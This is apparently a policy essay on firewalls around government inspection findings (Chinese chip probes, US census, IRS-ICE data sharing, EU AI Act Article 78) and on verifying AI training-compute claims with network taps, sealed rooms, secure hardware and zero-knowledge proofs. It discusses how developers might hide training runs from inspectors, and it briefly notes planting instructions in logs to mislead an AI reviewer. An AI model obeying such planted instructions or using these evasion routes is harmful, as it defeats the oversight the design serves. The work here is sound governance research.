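The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of the memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. The United States had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China the previous October, and Japan announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment on the day the review began. Seven weeks later, the regulator said Micron's products had serious security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not publish the technical evidence. Micron later estimated that about half its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong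 were at risk, which amounted to more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

Memory chips can have security flaws, and the United States has also restricted Chinese equipment without publishing everything it knew. But Birch's difficulty arises here on a much larger scale, because without the evidence nobody outside the regulator could tell whether Micron's chips were any worse than those of its South Korean competitors, which faced no such ban.

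China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included fair supply to Chinese customers. In December 2024, a week after new American export controls, the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept those conditions. On 15 September 2025, during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. The company was in an awkward position because American rules barred it from selling China some of the chips that Chinese customers wanted.

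In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

Timing alone is weak evidence, because the two countries have argued about chips almost constantly since 2022 and an honest investigation would probably also have started within a few weeks of some new restriction. Stronger evidence came in November 2025. After Trump and President Xi Jinping had met in South Korea, the White House said China had agreed to take steps to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the antitrust cases. It is hard to see why a trade deal should settle the investigations if they were only about whether companies had broken Chinese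 law.

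## Legal firewalls around inspection findings

A firewall is a set of legal and organisational rules meant to keep findings inside the inspecting body and prevent officials from using them for other purposes. It can't stop a hacker, and it does little to prevent an official from singling out a critic for inspection, although it may stop him from passing what he finds to another agency. Governments have built firewalls around census answers, tax returns and companies' reports of cyberattacks, and some of these firewalls have failed publicly.

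### The parts of a firewall

| Part | What it blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Reuse of compute records in, say, a subsidy negotiation | A purpose such as "AI security" covers almost anything |
| Closed list of recipients | Transfers to a trade ministry or an intelligence agency | Someone on the list passes the records on |
| Bar on use in unrelated enforcement | A search for tax or labour violations by a disfavoured firm | Officials take the hint and collect the same evidence again |
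| Separate custody | Browsing by colleagues, and one break-in that exposes everything | An order from above gives outsiders access |
| Access logs | Copying by insiders who expect nobody to notice | Nobody reads the log, or staff send the files by email |
| Penalties | Deliberate leaks | Prosecutors work for the government that wanted the transfer |
| Notice to the firm when data moves | Transfers that the firm would never discover | An exception for security covers the transfers that matter most |

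Most of these parts need someone outside the government to enforce them, and that person has to know that something happened. For example, a developer can ask a judge to stop a transfer only if it learns of it in time.

### Census answers in wartime

The US Census Bureau has one of the strictest firewalls in American law. Under Title 13 of the US Code, it may use the answers it collects only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, and may show individual forms only to sworn staff. An employee who breaks these rules can go to prison for up to five years. The bureau also surveys companies about their sales and costs, so the rules already protect commercial secrets.

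Congress overrode an earlier version of this protection in March 1942, when it passed the Second War Powers Act and allowed the Census Bureau to give its data to other agencies for the war. The bureau supplied the army with counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped it plan their forced removal from the West Coast. Those counts did not include names, but in 2007 the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported that in August 1943 the bureau had also given the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau answered the request in about a week.

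The officials seem to have broken no law, because Congress had suspended the legal protection. It returned in 1947, too late for anyone whose name had already been shared. A legislature could also suspend a compute firewall set out in an ordinary statute, and might do so in an emergency such as a confrontation with China over AI. The army's use of local counts has a parallel too, since a published total for a region with one large training cluster would describe a single developer.

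In 1961, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies of census reports that a paper company, St. Regis, had kept in its own files, because the law protected only the Census Bureau's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. A compute law would need to protect developers' copies too, or another agency could ask a developer for the summary it had prepared for the inspectors.

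### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Congress tightened American tax secrecy in 1976, after Watergate exposed the White House's use of tax information against its enemies. Section 6103 of the tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing returns with other agencies unless those agencies meet listed conditions. An agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax can ask for a taxpayer's address, but its request must include the taxpayer's name and an address. The recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and may use the answer only for that investigation.

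In April 2025, the treasury and homeland security secretaries signed an agreement that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) check immigrants' names and addresses against tax records. According to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026), the acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. The plaintiffs in *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026) said the IRS had consistently assured taxpayers that this would not happen. But section 6103 contains no special ban on disclosure for immigration enforcement, so the assurance depended on policy and ended when the policy changed.

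ICE then asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS made most of its matches by comparing names and taxpayer numbers, and accepted any address from ICE that included a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code. A district judge observed in her ruling that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still got an answer (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*). The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, all to a single ICE employee.

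The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of those disclosures, or under 2,400, involved an incomplete address from ICE. The judge counted about 42,695 violations, because the IRS had skipped the address check for every match it made by taxpayer number.

In February 2026, appeals judges in Washington refused to block the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer addresses with ICE. They held that the tax code probably lets the IRS release addresses in response to proper requests, and they declined to add a limit on bulk requests that Congress hadn't written. On 8 September, a panel unanimously upheld an order against the IRS's method of sharing the data, because the procedure didn't require ICE to supply an address or restrict the answers to people working on the cases. The IRS must now notify the district court before it shares more. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer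 data with ICE* (2026) quotes the panel's reasoning that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy".

A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they already hold. The government appealed, and at the October hearing judges suggested that the government's reading of the criminal-investigation exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

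The firewall partly worked. It specified exactly who could receive the data and what they had to supply first, so judges could enforce it, and they stopped further transfers. But the first court order came in November 2025, months after the IRS had begun sending the addresses. The Treasury's inspector general for tax also found that the agreement did not meet confidentiality requirements, as Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says* reports. An audit before the first transfer would have been more useful.

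The February ruling also suggests a less obvious risk for compute, that a law could protect a data centre's location too weakly. Section 6103 protects an address less than the contents of a return, which a criminal investigator outside the tax service normally needs a judge's order to get. Someone drafting a compute law might likewise treat the location as a basic identifying detail and save the strong protection for job logs, even though an intelligence agency might want the location more.

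Penalties have done little so far. Wilful disclosure of tax information is a felony, but the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, has been defending the transfers. Taxpayers can also sue for at least $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, or about $43 million for 42,695 disclosures. However, the law excuses good-faith misreadings of its terms, and officials could cite the February ruling to support their interpretation.

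### Cyber reports that regulators may not use

Congress took a different approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about attacks on their networks. The Act allows wide sharing of this information but restricts what officials may do with it. Under 6 U.S.C. § 1504, several departments receive a company's report, often automatically, and may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting fraud, espionage or trade secret theft. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

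The Act also requires audit capabilities and sanctions for officials who knowingly break the rules. A company keeps its trade secret protection when it shares a report. The Department of Homeland Security runs the system for receiving reports, and the president may add a second one at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. Reports therefore go first to a civilian agency, although the Defense Department is among the agencies that later receive them.

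An exception lets regulators use the reports to inform new cybersecurity rules, so a company's candid report could lead to an expensive obligation for its whole industry. The ban is also hard to enforce. If a regulator reads a report in March and opens an inquiry into the sender in May, the company would need the regulator's internal emails to show that the report led to the inquiry.

There is some evidence that officials have followed the Act's privacy rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent inspector general reviews found no improper sharing of personal information. That finding doesn't cover whether agencies used companies' reports to regulate them. The Act is also a weaker precedent for compulsory inspections, because companies share information under it voluntarily and can stop if the government misuses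 their reports.

A compute law also could not copy the ban on regulatory use in full, because an inspecting body must be able to act on a false compute claim. The law could allow inspection findings to be used to enforce the compute rules and forbid any other use of the findings.

The Act is in force as of early December 2026 under a stopgap extension. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it later that year until 30 January 2026 (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). It lapsed for a few days before another extension carried it to the end of September. The current stopgap expires on 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The long-term renewal stalled because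 Senator Rand Paul wants to attach a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that these short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act. But when the Act lapsed in 2025, its protections still applied to information that companies had shared before the deadline, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A compute law with an expiry date would need a clause that does the same, because a developer can't take back its job logs when the law expires.

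### The 2025 order against information silos

Many promises of confidentiality rest on an agency's own policies, which a president can change much faster than a statute. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered sharing such records between agencies, and also had to review their regulations for similar barriers.

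Silos do cost the government money, because some fraud succeeds when one agency can't see what another already knows. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it did not repeal section 6103 or census confidentiality.

An inspecting body's handbook would have no such protection. If a handbook rule let only six named analysts open job logs, a new administration could remove it within a month without asking Congress. Classifying the records would take them outside this particular order, but it would also involve the security agencies and make it harder for a developer to see its own file.

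### Secrets lost in chemical weapons inspections

The closest American model for a compute inspection law is the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors visit private chemical plants under this treaty to check what the owners have declared, so Congress had to deal with trade secrets from the start. The statute's confidentiality rules (22 U.S.C. § 6744) exempt companies' confidential information from public records requests. An official who wilfully leaks it can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the general Trade Secrets Act. The penalty also applies to former officials and to the international inspectors.

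To release a company's secrets in the national interest, the government must normally give 30 days' notice, hold a hearing if the company objects, and announce its decision at least 10 days before the release. It can skip the notice when security or law enforcement requires it.

But the law also has a wide gap, because the government must share the information with other federal agencies for enforcement of the chemical weapons law "or any other law", and it doesn't have to tell the company. A plant that admits treaty inspectors could end up with a fine from an environmental regulator. Congress may have wanted this, since few legislators would vote to let inspectors hide a crime. Under the same wording in a compute law, any federal agency with an enforcement case would be entitled to a developer's job logs.

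Section 6713 of the same title in the U.S. Code lets a company sue the government for compensation if it thinks it lost a secret through an inspection. The company must notify the government a year before suing, and the government spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means. The company then has to present enough initial evidence that an international inspector or official took or revealed its information without permission. If it does, the government must disprove the claim. The government can't plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally limits lawsuits against the state.

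This helps with the hardest part of a leak case, proving where the secret got out. However, the lighter burden of proof covers leaks by the international staff, not by American officials. Once a court has held the United States liable for a leak, the law also imposes sanctions of at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible and any foreign company that knowingly helped. A foreign government that knowingly helped can face sanctions for at least five years, although the president may waive them for security reasons.

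Judges must consider, among other things, whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. Such timing is useful evidence if a rival suddenly adopts an unusual chemical process, but it would prove less about a training technique because AI developers often arrive at similar methods within months of one another. The compulsory one-year wait could also last longer than the lead that the secret gave its owner.

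### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The main firewall for compute findings in Europe is Article 78 of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts hired to evaluate a model. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion is the best defence against a change of government, because a new government can't release deleted files by changing the law.

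Article 78 has broad exceptions. It refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits disclosure for press freedom, to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, and to protect any "legitimate interest" that the law recognises. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and duties to provide information under national criminal law still apply. The Commission and member states may also send confidential information, including a developer's records, to regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

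Article 78 also lacks an express rule that officials may use information only for the purpose for which they collected it. EU competition law has such a rule for the Commission's antitrust inspections, but it has limits. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information the Commission had sent them as evidence in their own cases. But it said they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could consider the information when deciding whether to open an investigation. A bar on unrelated enforcement can therefore keep a document out of court, but officials who have read it can still use what they learned to decide what to investigate.

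Article 78 also does not provide for access logs, penalties for officials or notice to the developer when its data is transferred. Other EU law fills some of these gaps. The EU treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave, and a company can sue the Commission for damages. But the article does not separate the AI Office from the parts of the Commission that fund European AI. A written rule barring officials who handle subsidies from opening inspection files would take little effort to adopt.

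### Inspectors outside the ministries

Governments can separate the people as well as the files. If the inspecting body sits outside the ministries for industry, trade and defence, an official in one of those ministries can't get a developer's chip counts just by asking a colleague. The official has to send a written request to another institution, whose head answers to someone else. The request creates a record and gives a lawyer time to refuse.

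Keeping inspectors in a separate agency gives little protection on its own when political leaders want the findings shared. The IRS and ICE belong to different departments, but the two secretaries signed an agreement to share data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are formally independent, yet both followed President Trump's order against Anthropic within days. An inspecting body would be harder to pressure if its budget were fixed for several years and a minister couldn't dismiss its directors at will.

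### Private auditors as a buffer

Under a stricter design, the government never receives the records, so officials can't misuse them. The state would accredit private auditors, who would examine a developer's chip-hours and job logs and report only whether its compute claim was accurate. The auditors would also have to state how precise their check was. If a developer declares 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the auditor confirms this to within 5%, the model is below the EU threshold. If the auditor can confirm it only to within 30%, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the state can't tell whether the model is below the threshold.

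The records would still exist, and another agency could demand them from the auditor. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the IRS sought the papers in which an accounting firm had analysed an oil company's possible tax debts. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect them, partly because an independent auditor has duties to the public as well as to its client. A compute law would have to protect auditors' papers explicitly to avoid the same result. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises and leave the records there, but this makes their conclusions harder to check later.

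Fees can also bias an inspector's findings. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

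A compute audit also compares a measurement with a legal limit, and the client badly wants to be on one side of it. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories to share among its auditors. If only five developers needed compute audits and one firm checked them all for equal fees, each client would provide a fifth of the firm's income from this work. The firm would also hold all five developers' secrets, which would make it as attractive a target for spies as a government store of the same secrets.

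The Gujarat reforms would still help. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the state could choose the auditor and have a second one repeat a sample of the checks at the developer's site. The state would then influence who does the audit without seeing the records. It would also have to stop officials from sending the toughest auditor to a critic every year, which random assignment would largely do.

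A private auditor working between rival states would need the trust of both governments, and few firms could earn it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose replacing the auditor with a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks on sensitive data without revealing it. They think that with a serious effort, governments could make rules on AI work in data centres verifiable within a few years.

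### What has to cross the wall

The inspecting body should pass some findings on to others. An inspector reading job logs might see that intruders are copying a developer's weights, or that a cloud customer is using the cluster to help build a biological weapon. He might also find 5,000 chips that export records list as shipped to another country.

American law already has models for such cases. Tax officials may alert the police to an imminent danger of death or physical injury. The 2015 cyber act refers to a "specific threat", useful wording because it excludes general worries about what AI might do. The act also covers threats of "serious economic harm", but a compute law would do better to omit that phrase because an ambitious trade official could interpret it too broadly.

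Inspectors seldom need to share everything they found in order to give a warning. If intruders are stealing weights, the inspecting body should tell the developer first, then tell the police when the intrusion happened and which machines were affected, and hand over the evidence of it. The police don't need the training recipe. Outside emergencies, a judge could decide whether evidence of a serious crime should go to prosecutors, as with tax returns. Chip smuggling is close enough to the purpose of an inspection that legislators should decide in advance whether inspectors may report it. Minor offences unrelated to compute could stay confidential, although inspectors would then sometimes have to keep quiet about wrongdoing they knew of. If a case reaches trial, the defendant may also need to see the evidence, and the cyber act has a clause on disclosure in criminal prosecutions (U.S. Code).

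Unclear rules can block transfers of information that they were meant to allow. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States kept intelligence and criminal investigations apart to protect suspects' rights, a separation officials called "the wall". In August 2001, FBI headquarters told a criminal investigator in New York that he couldn't join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack a plane two weeks later. The 9/11 Commission concluded that headquarters had misread the rules, which would have let the investigator take part. An inspector who finds stolen weights outside office hours needs a short list of what he may pass on and a duty officer to call. The developer should get a copy of whatever he sends, at once if possible and otherwise as soon as the danger has passed.

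## Checking a compute claim while collecting less data

Data minimization limits what inspectors collect to what they need to answer a specific question, whereas a firewall governs information they already have. Minimization is hard because even a single figure for training compute can reveal a lot.

### What one figure gives away

Each of the two standard estimates of training compute comes down to a short formula. The first, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses to calculate compute, starts from the model:

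training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to predict it and about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. The formula fits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters used.

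The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

Suppose a developer reports that it used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival knows from press reports and satellite photographs that the developer ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the manufacturer's website gives their peak speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would have performed 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival learns how efficiently the developer trains by dividing the reported figure by this maximum, which gives a utilization of about 39%.

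If the rival also knows that the model has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, it can use the first formula to calculate the amount of training data, which is 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹), or about 10¹⁴ tokens. That is 200 tokens per parameter. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 20 tokens per parameter produced the best model for a fixed amount of compute. A ratio ten times higher suggests that the developer trained a smaller model for longer, probably to make it cheaper to run. The total also suggests that the developer has found or generated 100 trillion tokens of usable data.

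The precision of these conclusions depends on the rival's other information. If the rival knows only that the cluster has between 80,000 and 120,000 chips, utilization could be anywhere from 32% to 48%. Rounding the reported figure makes utilization even harder to infer. If the developer said only that it used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, utilization could be anything from 13% up to the physical limit.

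A yes-or-no answer about a threshold reveals far less. The cluster in this example would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so anyone who knew about the cluster could already guess the answer. But a law would have to fix the thresholds in advance, because if inspectors could keep asking about new ones, each answer could halve the remaining range. Ten answers would then narrow a figure between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to within about half a percent.

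### A check that returns only a verdict

A yes-or-no answer from the developer is unverified, so several researchers have designed checks that test it against detailed records without giving those records to the inspecting body. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full transcript of the training. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript led to the saved weights.

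A newer design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It moves the recording from the chips to the network cables, so it could work with chips that companies already own. Cankaya wrote it for agreements between rival states, and a national inspecting body might not need all of its precautions. Applied to a training run, such a check would work roughly like this:

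1. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record what the cluster sends and receives. They turn each stretch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a record without revealing it.
2. The inspecting body receives only the codes. The developer keeps the records behind them, with a log of what the cluster was doing at each point.
3. Later, the inspector picks segments of the run at random. The developer has already committed to its records, so it can't change them to suit the choice.
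4. The developer loads the records for those segments into computers in a sealed room at its own site. The computers recalculate the codes. If one doesn't match, the developer has altered or lost the record.
5. The computers run each segment again, count the operations and compare the result with the recorded one.
6. Only a verdict leaves the room. If everything matches, it is a pass. If not, it lists the codes of the segments that failed.

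The codes are safe to hand over because changing one character of a record produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a code to a long record. But if the record is only a single figure, such as a compute total, an inspector could calculate the code for every plausible figure and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before calculating the code.

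The developer also needs to know that the taps send nothing except codes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that both sides receive the same signal. The developer can then recalculate every code and look for anything extra. The splitter is fused glass with no electronics, so both sides can inspect it. Another part of the design requires random numbers that neither side can steer. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The same procedure would suit the choice of segments.

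The sealed room is the hardest part to build. Cankaya would put at least three separate computers in it: one trusted by the developer, one trusted by the inspector and one from a third party. No information leaves the room unless all three produce the same answer. The powerful chips that repeat the training don't have to be trustworthy, because a simpler device keeps the recorded result from them so that a rigged chip can't copy it, and compares the results afterwards.

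Nuclear weapons researchers have built similar systems, which analysed the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail, so that the inspectors learned nothing about its design. But that calculation is small compared with repeating part of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Even in the nuclear field, according to Cankaya, three decades of work have not produced electronics that both sides trust, apart from extremely simple chips.

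Training is also harder to record than the everyday use of a finished model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed their taps for the data a model exchanges with the outside world as it answers users' questions, which is fairly little. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. Inspectors would have to tap those internal cables, which may not be practical at such speeds, or treat the whole cluster as one unit and rely more on re-running.

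An honest re-run may differ slightly from the original, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that accepts small numerical differences. Cankaya thinks exact matches are possible if the developer also records the type of chip, the software versions and how it divided the work. These records would make mistakes rarer, but they would also bring details of the cluster's design into the room.

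### How many segments to test

If a share *p* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of segments false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The length of the run makes almost no difference, so a check on a giant cluster needs about as many samples as a check on a small one. But if only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

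Whether 1% is good enough depends on the rule's compute threshold. In the example above, 1% of the cluster could perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so a developer that secretly diverted that share would need 300 days to train a model above the EU threshold. By then, an inspector who made 300 checks every 90 days would have made 900, with about a 1 in 8,500 chance of missing every false segment. Some researchers have proposed a much lower treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The same developer would reach that in 30 days, possibly before the first inspection.

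These figures assume that a check always detects a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Random checks also test only the work that appears in the records. Finding work that the developer omitted requires compute accounting, which the 39% utilization makes difficult. The other 61% of the cluster's theoretical capacity, or 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, may have gone to waste while chips waited for data. An inspector who sees only the totals can't tell this waste from a second, hidden training run. Timing the re-runs on similar hardware would help. If a segment originally took much longer than it should have, the chips may also have been doing other work.

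Shorter segments make the checks faster but require more storage. If the developer divides the 90-day run into 10,000 segments of 13 minutes each, 300 checks repeat 3% of the run, which would take 1,000 chips in the sealed room 270 days. With 100,000 segments of 78 seconds, the same 300 checks would take 27 days. But the developer has to save the model's weights at the start of every segment. At two bytes per parameter, the saved weights would take up 100 petabytes instead of 10, not counting anything else the re-run needs.

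Shorter segments also bring less training data into the room, but they don't protect the weights, because repeating even one training step requires the whole model as it stood at that moment. The room therefore needs the same security for one check as for 300.

### Four ways to limit what inspectors see

The sealed room is one design among several. The table compares four methods that could replace it or form part of it.

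| Method | What the inspector learns | What has to be trustworthy | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whatever the inspector sees and remembers | The inspector, and the developer's reasons for hiding things | Usable now, given written rules |
| Trusted execution environment | The output of a program that both sides have approved | The chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and the security of the building | On sale, but weak against a state that can reach the chip |
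| Hardware-signed compute record | A total, or only that it is below a limit | The sealed meter and everyone who designed and built it | No finished product |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise statement is true | The mathematics, and the choice of statement | Practical for some facts about small finished models, too slow for training |

Managed access lets inspectors into a site but allows the owner to cover sensitive items, switch them off or show only part of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this during challenge inspections, which one country can request if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that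 whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute.

In a data centre, inspectors under managed access could count chips, read their serial numbers and check the power meters with the screens turned off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a reviewer could read the job logs in a controlled room while the developer watches, and take away only what they remember. An expert can remember a lot, which is also why inspectors changing jobs is a risk. Petrie and colleagues think an AI might eventually review the logs instead, since it could report only its conclusion. However, the developer could try to mislead the AI by planting instructions in the logs.

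A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs a known program on data the machine's operator can't read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how an outsider can rely on one. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a code for the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector can check the signature from anywhere to confirm that the approved program is running. To check a compute claim, the program could read the job logs, add up the operations and output one word. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use or plan such designs to keep users' data private, so large companies have commercial reasons to improve the technology.

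Anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could forge a report from a chip that doesn't exist. An American inspector and an American developer might both trust Nvidia or Intel, but a Chinese inspector probably wouldn't. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that this kind of confidentiality is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities. The reports also cover only the protected program, so the operator could run undeclared work elsewhere on the same machine, which Gloria Z calls a "gaping hole".

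Hardware-signed compute records would address that gap by metering each chip. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, every AI chip shares a sealed case with a small processor that counts the chip's operations and signs receipts for them. When one chip's result feeds into another's calculation, the receipt goes with it. The processors then add up the receipts and can report only that the model took less than a certain number of FLOP. Opening the case erases the signing key. This design comes closest to the ideal because the inspector gets a reliable answer without learning the exact total. One open problem is compute hidden in the training data. If another model wrote the training text, for example, the receipts might miss the operations used to write it.

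Experts disagree about when such a meter will be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on, and they ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists tampering and trade-secret leaks among the problems researchers still have to solve, so the meter itself could leak secrets.

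A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer calculates the proof on its own machines, so it needs no sealed room. However, the calculation is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one step of training for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the model in the example above is 50,000 times larger.

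Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text. The developer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the text. They estimated the proving time by adding up measurements of the main parts of the calculation, and got 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor can check the result in under half a second. The method is useful for testing claims about a model's abilities, but it can't show how much compute went into training. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which reveals the number of parameters. With that number and a compute total, the auditor could work out the amount of training data.

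### The price of knowing less

Most of the methods that reveal the least information are also the least developed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months, but say it still needs practical testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted reliable answers in 2027 would therefore have to send inspectors into data centres or read sensitive records. Developers that object to such access have a good reason to help fund less intrusive methods.

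Governments can also combine several weaker checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical, and three depend on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If network taps and a whistleblower programme each had an independent 80% chance of exposing a hidden training run, at least one would expose it 96% of the time. The whistleblower programme would need limits, since an employee who reports a hidden run could also reveal trade secrets. The paper describes narrow, non-public reporting.

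For the most sensitive checks, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. One shared site would be easier to protect than a sealed room in every data centre. But developers would have to send their records there, which would bring back the risks of a shared store.

None of these methods covers a site that the inspecting body doesn't know about, which is one reason Rahman recommends tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers.

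Information can also escape from a monitored site by routes other than the network, such as radio signals. Developers could use these side channels to hide work from inspectors, and someone could use inspectors' equipment to steal secrets through them. Cankaya points out that the two risks need different standards. A very slow leak from a huge cluster may not matter, because a hidden training run needs to move a lot of data. In the sealed room, where the inspector's equipment handles the weights, even a tiny leak could be serious.

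### False alarms

Checking many random segments makes an inspection more likely to catch cheating, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose an honest segment fails its check once in a thousand times because of rounding, a software fault or a damaged record. With 300 checks, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in each inspection. To bring that down to 1%, the failure rate for honest segments would have to be about one in 30,000.

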